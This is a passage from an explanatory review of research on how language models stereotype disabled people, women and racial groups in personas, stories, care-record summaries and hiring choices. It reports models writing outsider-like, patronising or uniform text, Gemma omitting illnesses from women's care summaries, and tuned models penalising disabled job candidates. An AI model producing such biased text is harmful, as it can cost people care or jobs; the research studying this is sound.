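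The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and nearly every measure. The researchers also sorted each answer into one of five categories, for example by how difficult it made life in America seem. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a question 100 times, their answers tended to fall into only three categories. When the models spoke as nonbinary people, they often described having their pronouns ignored. One nonbinary participant called the matter "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

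This flattening affected white men as well as Black women. It isn't the same as homogeneity bias, because a model could flatten every group equally. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that the effect is still more harmful for marginalised groups, because people have historically portrayed them as all alike. A reader who meets 20 identical white lawyers in fiction has probably met many different ones elsewhere, but may not know any blind lawyers.

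### Answers that sound like an outsider's

The same study tested whether models answer like members of a group or like outsiders imagining what members would say. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as a member of a group they didn't belong to. The study then compared four models' answers with both sets of human answers, using six measures of similarity. For the question about life in America, the table shows how many of the 24 combinations of model and measure were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers. There were two questions about politics, so that topic has 48 combinations.

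| Persona | Life in America | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When asked to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Blind people have opinions about immigration for the same reasons as everyone else, and few would start by discussing images. GPT-4o-mini did something similar in the biographies that treated a scholar's blindness as the key to her work.

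However, the study's category of impaired vision included colour-blind people and people with low vision. A model or a sighted person asked to imagine impaired vision will probably think of someone who sees very little, while a colour-blind participant answering as himself might not mention his eyes. Some of the gap between the models and the group may therefore come from the vague label. A study limited to blind people could find a smaller gap.

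The result for white people is the most surprising, because American texts usually treat whiteness as the default and leave it unstated, an advantage the prompt removed by naming it. White Americans seldom discuss their own race, so a text that dwells on being white will sound like an outsider's idea of them. Models can evidently stereotype the majority too when a prompt asks for a white man instead of just a man. In a lighter example from the other study of personas, the distinctive words for white men include "beer", "stubble", "outdoor" and "honesty".

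The outsider effect disappeared when people and models judged whether a message was toxic or rewrote something more positively, as identity made little difference to their answers. The effect seems to depend on how much a task lets writers talk about themselves.

### Who appears when the prompt names nobody?

Most people who ask for a story don't specify the characters' race or gender, so Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) left identity out of their prompts in *Laissez-Faire Harms*. They collected 500,000 very short stories about American students, workers, couples, friends and siblings from five 2023 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. They inferred gender from pronouns and similar words, and race from first names, mostly using voter records in which 27 million people in Florida had stated their race. A character named Sarah, for example, counts as 75% white because 75% of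 people with that name are white.

To find out who was missing, they compared the characters with the American population:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

A ratio of 1 means a group appears as often as expected. Between 71% and 84% of the characters were white, depending on the model and topic, and the typical ratio for white people was about 1.3. For the other racial groups, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Women were slightly overrepresented, but nonbinary characters appeared only a tenth as often as expected. Fewer than 3% of the love stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

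In half of the prompts, one character had more power than the other, for example a star student who mentors a struggling one. Minority characters were much more common in the stories from these prompts, mostly in the weaker role. The table shows how often some names occurred in the classroom stories.

| Name | No difference in power | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
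| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

In 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, the struggling student was called Maria about 18% of the time, and the star only 0.5% of the time. In a story by Claude 2.0, John is the best student in his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing her own language.

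Shieh and colleagues summarise such differences with a subordination ratio, a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. Some ratios are very large, such as 1,309 for Latino students in Claude 2.0's stories. These come from dividing by a number close to zero, so they are a poor guide to how often a group appears. Ahmed, for example, was never the star student, but he was the struggling student in fewer than 0.2% of the stories. Maria's ratio of 37 is much lower than Juan's 184, but the stories have six times as many struggling students named Maria as Juan.

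The prompts may also have encouraged the pattern. In the published examples, "American" describes only the more powerful character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A writer could reasonably conclude that the other student isn't American. When one prompt asked for an American software developer who mentors a new employee, PaLM 2 made the employee Indian and had her adjust to American work culture. Rerunning the prompts with both characters described as American would show how much of the pattern remains. It probably wouldn't disappear, because nothing in the prompt suggests that a foreign student should be the one who struggles with Spanish.

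Shieh and colleagues also found exceptions. Girls and women were more often star students than struggling ones, although they were more often in the weaker role at work. Characters named Priya and Amari were usually star students, but only because one model, PaLM 2, repeatedly wrote them that way. The study didn't measure disability, so it can't show how often disabled characters appear in stories when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

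### Defaults that change with the subject

The Marked Words method treats men as the unmarked group, which may fairly describe how people write about lawyers, but not nurses. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for short, realistic love stories about a nurse, and had three other models judge the nurse's gender and the kind of couple. In one condition the model wrote freely, and in others it had to continue an opening supplied by the researcher, such as "At the altar, the nurse and his partner". Each condition had 201 stories. The percentages below average the three judges' verdicts.

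| Opening | Nurse is a woman | Nurse is a man | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| "her partner" | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| "his partner" | 12 | 87 | 20 |

When the model was given no opening, the judges could seldom find a male nurse in its stories. Most nurses are women in reality too, but the model went well beyond a simple majority. The opening with "her" barely changed the kind of story, because the model was already writing about women. Male nurses were the exception, and when the opening specified a man, a fifth of the nurses had a same-sex partner, compared with 1% of the female ones. Both openings contain the word "partner", so that word can't explain the difference.

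Some stories even contradicted the pronoun in the prompt. In one continuation of "the nurse and his partner", Sarah is the nurse, and her fiancé Marcus reheats dinner for her when she comes home late from her shifts. The evidence comes from one small model and one prompt, but it shows why researchers shouldn't fix the unmarked group in advance for every topic. The model's default nurse is a woman, so a study of male and female nurses that treated men as the default would have the comparison backwards.

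Rickman found no difference between Llama 3's summaries of care records for men and women. The model had detailed records to work from, whereas a request for a persona or a love story leaves it to invent almost everything.

### What disability shares with other identities

Models often make a person's identity the main subject of the text, whether the person is nonbinary, Middle Eastern or disabled. A nonbinary persona talks about gender norms, and a blind one brings up blindness when asked about immigration. The word "proud" is typical of both disabled and Hispanic personas. Models rarely insult any of these groups outright.

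Language models' praise for disabled people's resilience is most similar to their praise for Black women's, but the surrounding words differ. Black women's resilience appears with "ancestors", "sister" and "justice", which suggest a family and a shared history. Disabled people's resilience appears with "despite", "overcoming" and "defied", and what they overcome is usually their own body. Both kinds of praise can make hardship look like an opportunity to show character, but only the praise for disabled people treats their identity as the hardship.

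The women in reference letters help others, while disabled characters more often receive help, as Maria and Ahmed do in the classroom stories. Maria needs help with a particular subject and is usually doing well by the end of the story, whereas the supervision of adults with intellectual disabilities doesn't end. Neither the letters nor the classroom stories have a real equivalent of praising a blind woman for making coffee.

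Exotic looks and foreign origins are prominent in texts about race but not in the word lists for disability. There is also less reason for a text to change with a person's race than with a disability, since race does not affect how a lawyer reads a contract, while blindness may. The strict standard of counterfactual fairness, under which a model should write the same text whoever the person is, is therefore easier to defend when only the lawyer's race changes in a work profile.

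Many people belong to several of these groups, and it isn't clear how models write about them. Cheng and colleagues, Lutz and colleagues, and Wan and Chang combined race with gender but left out disability, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested disability separately. If Dana Reyes were a blind Black woman, a model might praise her resilience both for being blind and for being a Black woman, or it might write about her blindness and leave out her race and gender. Combining the word lists for each group wouldn't answer the question, because combinations of identities can have typical words of their own.

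## Do the differences come from stereotypes in the training data?

A model that praises a blind lawyer's resilience could have learned to do so from web pages, exaggerated what it learned there, picked up the tendency during alignment training, or followed a hint in the request. There is some evidence for each explanation. Models learn associations between groups and traits early in training, roughly in line with how often people write the words together. But much online writing about disability is grim, at least when it concerns mental illness, so imitation alone may not explain why models write so cheerfully about disability.

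Each explanation makes its own prediction.

| Possible source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Associations in the training text | The text links the same words to the same groups, and changing the text changes the output |
| Amplification by the model | The model links them more strongly than its training text does, even before alignment training |
| Alignment training | After this training, the same model writes fewer insults and as much praise as before, or more |
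| Wording of the prompt | Stereotypes in one model's output come and go as the request changes |

All four could be true at once.

### What surrounds disability in online text

Besides testing toxicity scores, Hutchinson and colleagues examined which topics surround mental illness by comparing comments that mention it with comments that don't, in a public set of online comments. They used the same weighted log-odds method as Marked Words and read the 100 terms most distinctive of the first group. Some concerned treatment, such as "help" (z-score 9.7) and "medication" (6.2). Others were "homeless" (12.2), "guns" (8.4), "drugs" (6.2) and "police" (4.8).

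These scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers repeated 1,030 toxic comments about mental illness until they had 3,859, to match the number of non-toxic ones, and the formula counts each copy as a separate comment. A word scoring 12.2 would almost certainly pass without the copies. The other types of disability had fewer than 100 comments each, too few to analyse. Developers use these comments to train toxicity filters, not chatbots, so the comments are only a sample of how people write about mental illness online.

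A model that simply imitated such comments would mention guns and homelessness when writing as a person with depression. BERT, a 2018 language model with no alignment training, came closer to this than current chatbots do. When Hutchinson and colleagues had it complete sentences of the form "A deaf person is ___", it produced a larger share of negative words for most phrases describing disabled people than for sentences that didn't mention disability. The most distinctive words of the newer models that Bombieri and colleagues tested included "grateful" and "journey".

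Open training corpora, which anyone can download and search, allow a more direct test. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte corpus, analyses which words share a sentence, but it focuses on gender, religion and race. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) counted pairs of words in Wikipedia, a common source of training text. "Muslim" and "terrorist" shared a sentence 646 times, and "Hindu" and "religious" 1,310 times. Models trained on Wikipedia have therefore been trained on text containing these associations, but the counts include sentences that object to a stereotype as well as those that express it.

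Guilbeault and Desikan compared internet text with model output on a much larger scale. They took people's ratings of about 100,000 English words and phrases, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and measured how strongly internet text associates each one with men or women. The average rating was 3.42 for the tenth of terms most associated with women and 2.83 for the tenth most associated with men. In separate experiments, people and language models were asked for the first words that came to mind in response to a given word. Both gave more masculine answers to more abstract words.

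We would expect this match if models absorb patterns from text, but the correlation is weak. It averages −0.17, which means that gender associations account for about 3% of the variation in concreteness. The researchers also estimated the associations in internet text using 12 language models trained on such text, so the two sides of the comparison aren't fully independent. And the study concerns concepts, so it doesn't show that a model would describe a male lawyer in more abstract terms than a female one.

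### From training text to preference

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, linked models' preferences to the text they were trained on. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Each test item is a pair of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so 50% means no preference.

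For each pair, the researchers also used pointwise mutual information to measure how much more strongly the training text connects, for example, Italy with "lazy" than with "diligent". At the start of training, this difference was unrelated to the models' preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the two were correlated in both OLMo 2 and an older model called Pythia. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and changed little afterwards.

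A correlation like this could have other causes. Yahia and colleagues tested the effect of training text more directly by comparing 25 models that differed only in that text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it raised the race scores on one and lowered them on the other. Training on one corpus produced an overall score of 61.0% and training on another produced 61.9%, yet a mixture of the two, with 75% from the second, produced 63.5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a mixture can hardly contain more stereotypes than either corpus alone.

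Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. Ten models trained on identical text from different random starting points differed by up to 19 percentage points in their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance. With only one model per text, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the text or from chance. All 25 texts also came largely from the same kinds of sources, and none had stereotypes specifically removed.

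Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, did remove them. They had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and classified each result as positive, neutral or negative. Models tended to be positive about "we" and negative about "they", a pattern also found in human groups. The researchers then trained some of the models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The next table shows how much higher the odds of a positive sentence were for "we" than for "they", and how much higher the odds of a negative sentence were for "they" than for "we".

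| Models | Positive about "we" | Negative about "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on partisan posts | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |
| After training on partisan posts | 4.6 times | 6.5 times |

Finally, they retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on filtered versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences or half of the negative "they" sentences made little difference. Removing all sentences of one kind helped more, and removing all of both kinds returned the model to about its original level or below.

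This is good evidence that training text causes stereotyped output, because the researchers changed the text and kept the model the same. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij, 2021) supports this conclusion, finding that further training on news quickly shifts a model's stereotypes. However, the filter removed exactly the kinds of sentence that the researchers then counted, and it applied only to the additional training. If praise for disabled people works the same way, a developer who deleted half the sentences like "Despite her blindness, she succeeded" might see little change.

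### Do models exaggerate what they learn?

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, gave six models the headlines of New York Times articles and the first three words of each opening paragraph. None of the models had received alignment training, and all the articles appeared after the models' release. The human-written paragraphs had a gender imbalance, and five of the six models increased it.

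That result alone doesn't show that the models exaggerated the gender imbalance in their training text. They learned mostly from web pages, which may be more imbalanced than the New York Times, so they could have been reproducing that imbalance accurately.

Some of the exaggeration may also come from the temperature setting. The program raises each word's probability *p* to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

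*p*′ = *p*^(1/τ) / Σ *p*^(1/τ)

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. At that setting, a model that had learned to write "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% would write "he" 77% of the time.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the first OLMo model with its training corpus, Dolma. They counted the words for men and women in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. They then generated more than three million texts with the base model (the model before alignment training) and two later versions. The table shows how far the gender balance was from 50–50, in percentage points, for some sectors. In a single occupation, a distance of 32 means that one gender has an 82% share.

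| Sector | Training corpus | Base model | After training on example answers | After training on preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Management | 30 | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Administrative support | 10 | 12 | 24 | 31 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |

The base model's output had a larger gender imbalance than its corpus in nearly every sector. The sampling settings made little difference, so temperature can't be the main reason. The main reason might be that the researchers counted gendered words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarded any text with words for both genders. If every text contained two gendered words, each with a 70% chance of being male, then 84% of the texts with words for only one gender would be male, even though the model hadn't amplified the imbalance.

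Hu and colleagues applied the same measure to four web corpora and to base models, and found a modest difference. The odds of a positive sentence were 1.68 times as high for "we" as for "they" in the corpora, and 1.93 times as high in the models. The odds of a negative sentence were 1.69 times as high for "they" as for "we" in the corpora, and 2.15 times as high in the models. Most individual models didn't differ significantly from the human average. Models therefore seem to amplify tendencies in their training text in some cases, but probably not enough to turn a slight tendency into the near-constant use of "despite" in the biographies of disabled people.

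### Does alignment training add the praise?

According to the overcorrection hypothesis, alignment training causes the excessive praise that Bombieri and colleagues call overcompensation. They describe as its results positive idealisation, in which a model gives people only flattering traits, such as strength or grace, and toxic positivity, in which it uses cheerful language to play down the difficulties they face.

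Alignment training could have this effect by only removing insults or by adding praise. Suppose that 20% of a base model's sentences about blind people are insulting, 30% are praise and 50% are neutral. If the training only removes the insults, praise rises to 37.5% and neutral sentences to 62.5%, but there are still three sentences of praise for every five neutral ones. If the ratio of praise to neutral sentences also rises, the training has added praise.

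The word lists fit the hypothesis. BERT's completions about disability were often negative, but later models write very positively about it. Cheng and colleagues found only flattering or neutral racial stereotype words in personas by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without training to follow instructions. The models with this training were significantly less negative about "they", but not significantly less positive about "we".

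Newer models also refuse to apply negative stereotypes more often than positive ones. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, sentences about a person with some quality and had them choose a group to fill the blank. For race, the models refused 13.6% of the prompts with negative qualities, such as "criminal", and 3.4% of those with positive ones, such as "respected". For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. But this protection is weak, because the models still answered most of the negative prompts and nearly always chose the stereotyped group.

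None of this proves that alignment training causes the praise. BERT and GPT-4o-mini differ in size, age and training text as well as alignment, and they did different tasks. The praise could also come from the training text. People made inspirational posters about disabled children before chatbots existed, and newspapers and charities may use the same language. Reddit posts by disabled people contain little of this praise, but models also learn from many other writers.

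### Associations that survive

If alignment training mostly suppresses insults, the associations behind them should still be there. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight alignment-trained models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question didn't make clear which person had done something, it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time.

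The researchers then gave the models a list of words and two labels, and asked them to put one label next to each word. With the labels "white" and "black", GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, such as "awful". Across the models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. Among the health stereotypes, the associations for disability and age were stronger than those for mental illness. When the models had to choose between people in everyday situations, their choices also tended to disadvantage disabled people.

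The test has no neutral answer, so a slight tendency can determine every choice. The labels "black" and "white" may also distort the results. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used a similar test on Llama 3. The base model linked "black" with negative words 64% of the time, and the version with alignment training did so 91% of the time. With typical Black and white names instead of the colour words, the aligned version's figure fell to 39%. Apparently this version often treated "black" as a colour when the context was ambiguous. Bai and colleagues also found a weaker effect with names of African origin, so part of their result for "black" may have little to do with people.

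They tested no base models, so they can't show that the associations date from before alignment training. Yahia and colleagues can show this because they used both base and tuned models. They disturbed a model's internal representation of a word like "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotyped sentence, and then restored part of the original state. In three model families, a state copied from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own state did, so alignment training had left the representation largely intact.

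*Aligning to What?* (2025) similarly reports that preference training had little effect on the traits two models associated with different groups. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024), all but one of the models disproportionately selected transgender and nonbinary people for stigmatising texts, both before and after alignment training.

Most of these tests measure how models rate or match given words, which might have little to do with how they write. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, checked this by also having models write character profiles. The groups linked to each stereotype in the profiles were consistent with those linked to it in the models' probabilities.

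### The same model before and after

The best way to test the overcorrection hypothesis is to compare stories from one model at different stages of training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) did this for gender with OLMo 3, a newer open model. The base model and three successive versions wrote 9,600 stories about men and women in 15 occupations.

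The stories were less positive after alignment training. Sentiment and regard both fell by roughly one standard deviation for women and by even more for men. This is evidence against a general increase in praise, though women did gain relative to men. But the base model was given an opening to continue, while the later versions were asked to cover the person's challenges, among other things, which would naturally make their stories less cheerful.

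The comparison between men and women is more reliable because both had the same prompt at each stage. In the base model's output, stories about women varied slightly more in content than stories about men. Alignment training made the men's stories more varied by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but the women's by at most 0.3, which left the women's stories more uniform than the men's. This training may therefore contribute to homogeneity bias.

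Word counts in the tuning data didn't explain the changes. When the prompt left gender out, alignment training roughly tripled the odds that the model would write the worker as a woman. But the data for the first tuning stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and it mostly associated these occupations with men.

The best before-and-after evidence on disability comes from hiring choices rather than prose. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten base models with their tuned versions. Alignment training increased the models' preference for women and Black candidates about fivefold, as the overcorrection hypothesis predicts, but it also made the penalty for disabled candidates 152% larger. The paper's figures imply that the base models chose disabled candidates about 3% less often than equally qualified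 others, and the tuned models about 8% less often.

Part of this increase occurred because the base models chose almost at random, while the tuned models' choices depended much more on everything in the application. The weight on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, more than the disability penalty did, so disability counted for less relative to qualifications after alignment training.

Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the tuning data may explain why disabled candidates didn't benefit. Of the safety examples used to tune OLMo 3, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples with arguments for a group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. With only three groups, though, disability would come last by chance a third of the time. A model could praise disabled people in a profile and still reject them for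 a job, so the hiring result doesn't rule out overcorrection in prose.

### Less variety in newer models

Alignment training might also make praise more repetitive by narrowing a model's choice of words. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared news paragraphs by base models from 2023 with paragraphs by newer tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They used a detailed grammar of English to sort words into types and calculated the Shannon index:

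*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of words belonging to type *i*. The index is high when a text draws evenly on many types. It was clearly lower for the newer models, and their sentence structures had also become less varied, while human news writing had barely changed. If a model has fewer ways to write any sentence, it may reuse the same few words whenever a character is disabled.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The paragraphs weren't about disabled people, and the two generations of models differ in much more than alignment training. The newer models had instructions to write as professional journalists, while the older ones continued a headline. The older models also had a stronger penalty for repeating words (1.1 versus 1.05), which would make their vocabulary more varied. Gadhia and colleagues found the opposite in OLMo 3, whose stories shared fewer phrases after alignment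 training, although its prompts had also changed.

### How much depends on the prompt?

Some differences appear only because the prompt names a group. When Gadhia and colleagues let OLMo 3 choose the worker's gender, alignment training affected the variety of stories about men and women in much the same way. The stories about women became more uniform only when the prompt said the worker was a woman.

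The type of task also affects how much bias a model shows. When Kumar and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose between two groups for a role, it picked the stereotyped one every time it didn't refuse. When it completed sentences, only 57% of its answers fitted the stereotype. These two figures go against the researchers' argument that models show less stereotyping in obvious tests of bias than in subtler ones. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a few models could respond to both a bare "We are" and a longer request. The longer request reduced both biases in one model and increased both in another.

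Prompts don't always have much influence. Thaler and colleagues used positive, negative and neutral prompts about each occupation. Prompt type and sampling settings together explained less than 3% of the variation in gender. The prompt probably matters more when it draws attention to an identity, as in the request to add a forgotten "important detail" to a biography.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

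A researcher could test all four explanations with one open model. The base and tuned versions would both continue the same opening, such as "Dana Reyes is a blind lawyer. On Monday morning she", with a left-handed lawyer as the control. Using several openings would show how much the results depend on the prompt. The researcher would also search the training corpus for passages about blind and left-handed people and count how often phrases from the continuations appear there.

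For "despite", let *r* be its frequency in texts about blind people divided by its frequency in the control texts. Then:

ln *r*(tuned) = ln *r*(corpus) + [ln *r*(base) − ln *r*(corpus)] + [ln *r*(tuned) − ln *r*(base)]

The terms on the right stand for the training text, amplification and alignment training. Suppose "despite" were 3 times as frequent for blind people in the corpus, 4 times in the base model's texts and 8 times in the tuned model's. The logarithms are 1.10, 1.39 and 2.08, so about 53% of the final difference would already be present in the corpus, 14% would appear during pretraining and 33% during alignment training.

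These shares show where the difference appears, but not what caused it. To test the cause, the researcher would train a second model on an altered corpus, with sentences like "Despite being blind, she won the case" rewritten as "She won the case", and give it the same alignment training. If the corpus is the source, "despite" should become about equally common for both lawyers. If the difference returns after alignment training, the tuning data can introduce it even when the corpus doesn't. Each version would need to be trained from several random starting points, given how much chance affected the scores for physical appearance.

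Researchers have already done several parts of this experiment.

| Study | Compared base and tuned models | Searched training text | Altered training text | Included disability | Analysed generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | yes | web corpora | additional training only | no | single sentences |
| Thaler and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | gender words only |
| Yahia and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, but not stereotypes specifically | yes | no |
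| Gadhia and colleagues | yes | tuning data only | no | no | full stories |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | yes | tuning data only | no | yes | no |

None of these five studies compares stories about disabled people before and after alignment training. Such a comparison would be fairly easy, because every stage of OLMo 3 is public. Researchers could add blind and left-handed workers to the prompts of Gadhia and colleagues, and give every version of the model the same opening, to see whether the praise appears before or after alignment training. Altering the pretraining text is harder, but the 25 models compared by Yahia and colleagues show that it is feasible for models with about a billion parameters. Models that small might write clumsy stories, but these would still show whether the word "despite" disappears.

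## What happens when this writing enters care records and hiring?

A council may use a summary of someone's needs to decide how much care to provide, and a recruiter's notes can determine who gets an interview. Wording in these documents can therefore harm people directly, whereas few people lose anything directly when a model makes a fictional lawyer too courageous. This harm occurs only if a model writes differently about two people in the same situation and a reader acts on the difference. There is good evidence that some models write differently in care records, but most of the evidence on how readers act comes from experiments in which the reader is another language model.

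### The same care record for a man and a woman

When social workers in England assess someone's care needs, they write a short portrait of the person. Rickman obtained portraits of older people that a London local authority had recorded between 2010 and 2020. After removing duplicates, very short and very long texts, and those that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, Rickman had 617 portraits, 361 about women and 256 about men. Rickman then paired each one with a version about the other gender. In one example, the first text describes Mrs Smith, who is 87, has reduced mobility and lives in a one-bedroom flat, and the second gives the same details for Mr Smith.

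Four models summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Gemma were small open models from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019. Each model wrote summaries with six length limits, producing 3,702 summaries per gender.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in sentiment, topics or individual words. Gemma showed the most, and the table gives some of its word counts.

| Word | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
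|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. Given the same record, it wrote "Mr. Smith is a disabled individual who lives in a sheltered accommodation" for a man and "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current living situation and her care needs" for a woman. In another pair, Gemma described the man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and wrote of the woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

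In profiles of disabled people, "despite" tends to introduce praise. It does so here too, but in a care record the praise could lead to Mrs Smith getting less support, because councils allocate care according to need.

Gemma also left details out of women's summaries. One man was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", which the woman's summary reduced to "health complications". To check whether Gemma had invented the men's illnesses, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. The four models tested invented only 18 diagnoses in almost 1.6 million opportunities, so the men's summaries were more complete. Mentioning more illnesses also made them more negative in tone, and anyone who judged fairness by sentiment would have concluded that Gemma treated women better.

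Some of these differences are small. "Unable" occurs about once in every 10 summaries for men and once in every 13 for women, and words for physical health are only about 5% more frequent for men. The figures for "disabled" are the most striking but the least reliable. With six summaries per record, 18 uses could come from as few as three people, and BART had the opposite pattern, with 18 uses for women and none for men. There is much more evidence for the general pattern that Gemma writes about men directly and about women indirectly.

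### Does it matter that Llama 3 prepared the texts?

Llama 3 also corrected the spelling and punctuation of every portrait and then wrote the version for the other gender. It could have introduced differences, for example by softening a description when it changed a man to a woman. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. This check would catch an added or missing phrase, but not a one-word substitution such as "declines" for "refuses".

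Errors like this probably don't explain Gemma's results. All four models received the same pairs, and if the pairs had differed much, Llama 3's own summaries should have differed too.

A more plausible concern is that the preparation made Llama 3 look better than it is. A model may produce more even summaries from text it has tidied than from a social worker's original, with its typing errors and abbreviations. Rickman found the same contrast between the two models in about 400 synthetic case notes, but language models wrote those as well. Repeating the test with texts prepared by Gemma, or by a simple program that replaces only names, titles and pronouns, would settle the question. Rickman also cites conflicting results from other studies. In one, Llama 3 did better than Gemma on similar tests, but in another it showed more gender bias when summarising material from Wikipedia.

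The study included no models released after 2024, and its two newer models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. A council choosing a system today would need to repeat the test, which is fairly easy to do with Rickman's published code.

### Would the woman get less care?

Rickman measured wording and omissions, and inferred the effect on care. The inference is reasonable. If a man and a woman have the same complex medical history, but a care manager reads about his history and her town house, the manager may well think his case is more urgent. Rickman expects a later in-person assessment to correct some of this, but not all.

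However, no care workers read the summaries, and some of the wording could have the opposite effect. "Needs" appears more often in the women's summaries than in the men's (3,656 times, compared with 3,209), and a manager might find "requires assistance with daily living activities" more useful than "unable to meet his needs at home". Experienced staff may also ignore phrases like "the text describes" and open the full record.

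No published experiment seems to have had care workers make decisions from such summaries. The closest evidence concerns clinicians reading text written by people. *Words Matter*, an analysis of language in mental health records, cites studies in which clinicians who read case descriptions with stigmatising language tended to have more negative attitudes towards the patient than those who read descriptions without it. Gemma's summaries of women weren't stigmatising, though, so these studies support only the general idea that wording influences professionals.

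A test with care workers could use vignettes (short descriptions of hypothetical people). According to *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*, vignettes suit this kind of test because two versions can differ by only one or two words. They also need to be realistic. For *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers' complex decision-making*, researchers worked with senior social workers to write four cases, each with 22 to 32 informative sentences on one side of paper.

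In such a test, each care worker would read summaries about many people and decide how many hours of care each person should get and how soon. Nobody would see both versions of the same case. The researcher would also swap the names and pronouns in half of the finished summaries, so that some workers read Gemma's wording for women in a summary about a man. Without this step, a difference in hours could come from the workers' own views about men and women. Another group would also have access to the full record, to test whether having the record corrects the impression left by the summary.

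The number of decisions needed for each wording is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the decisions, after allowing for differences between cases and between workers. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. If σ were six hours a week and Δ one hour, *n* would be about 564. Then 57 care workers with 20 summaries each would be enough, so a large council could run the study with its own staff.

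In some services, another model will process this text next. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes previous audits of medical models, most of which found bias. In one audit, adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of the answers from six models. Adding any detail at all could account for some of those changes.

### Two hiring managers discuss a disabled candidate

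*ABLEIST* examines what models write about disabled people who apply for jobs. The researchers asked six models to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a 35-year-old with five years' experience as a schoolteacher or software developer. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

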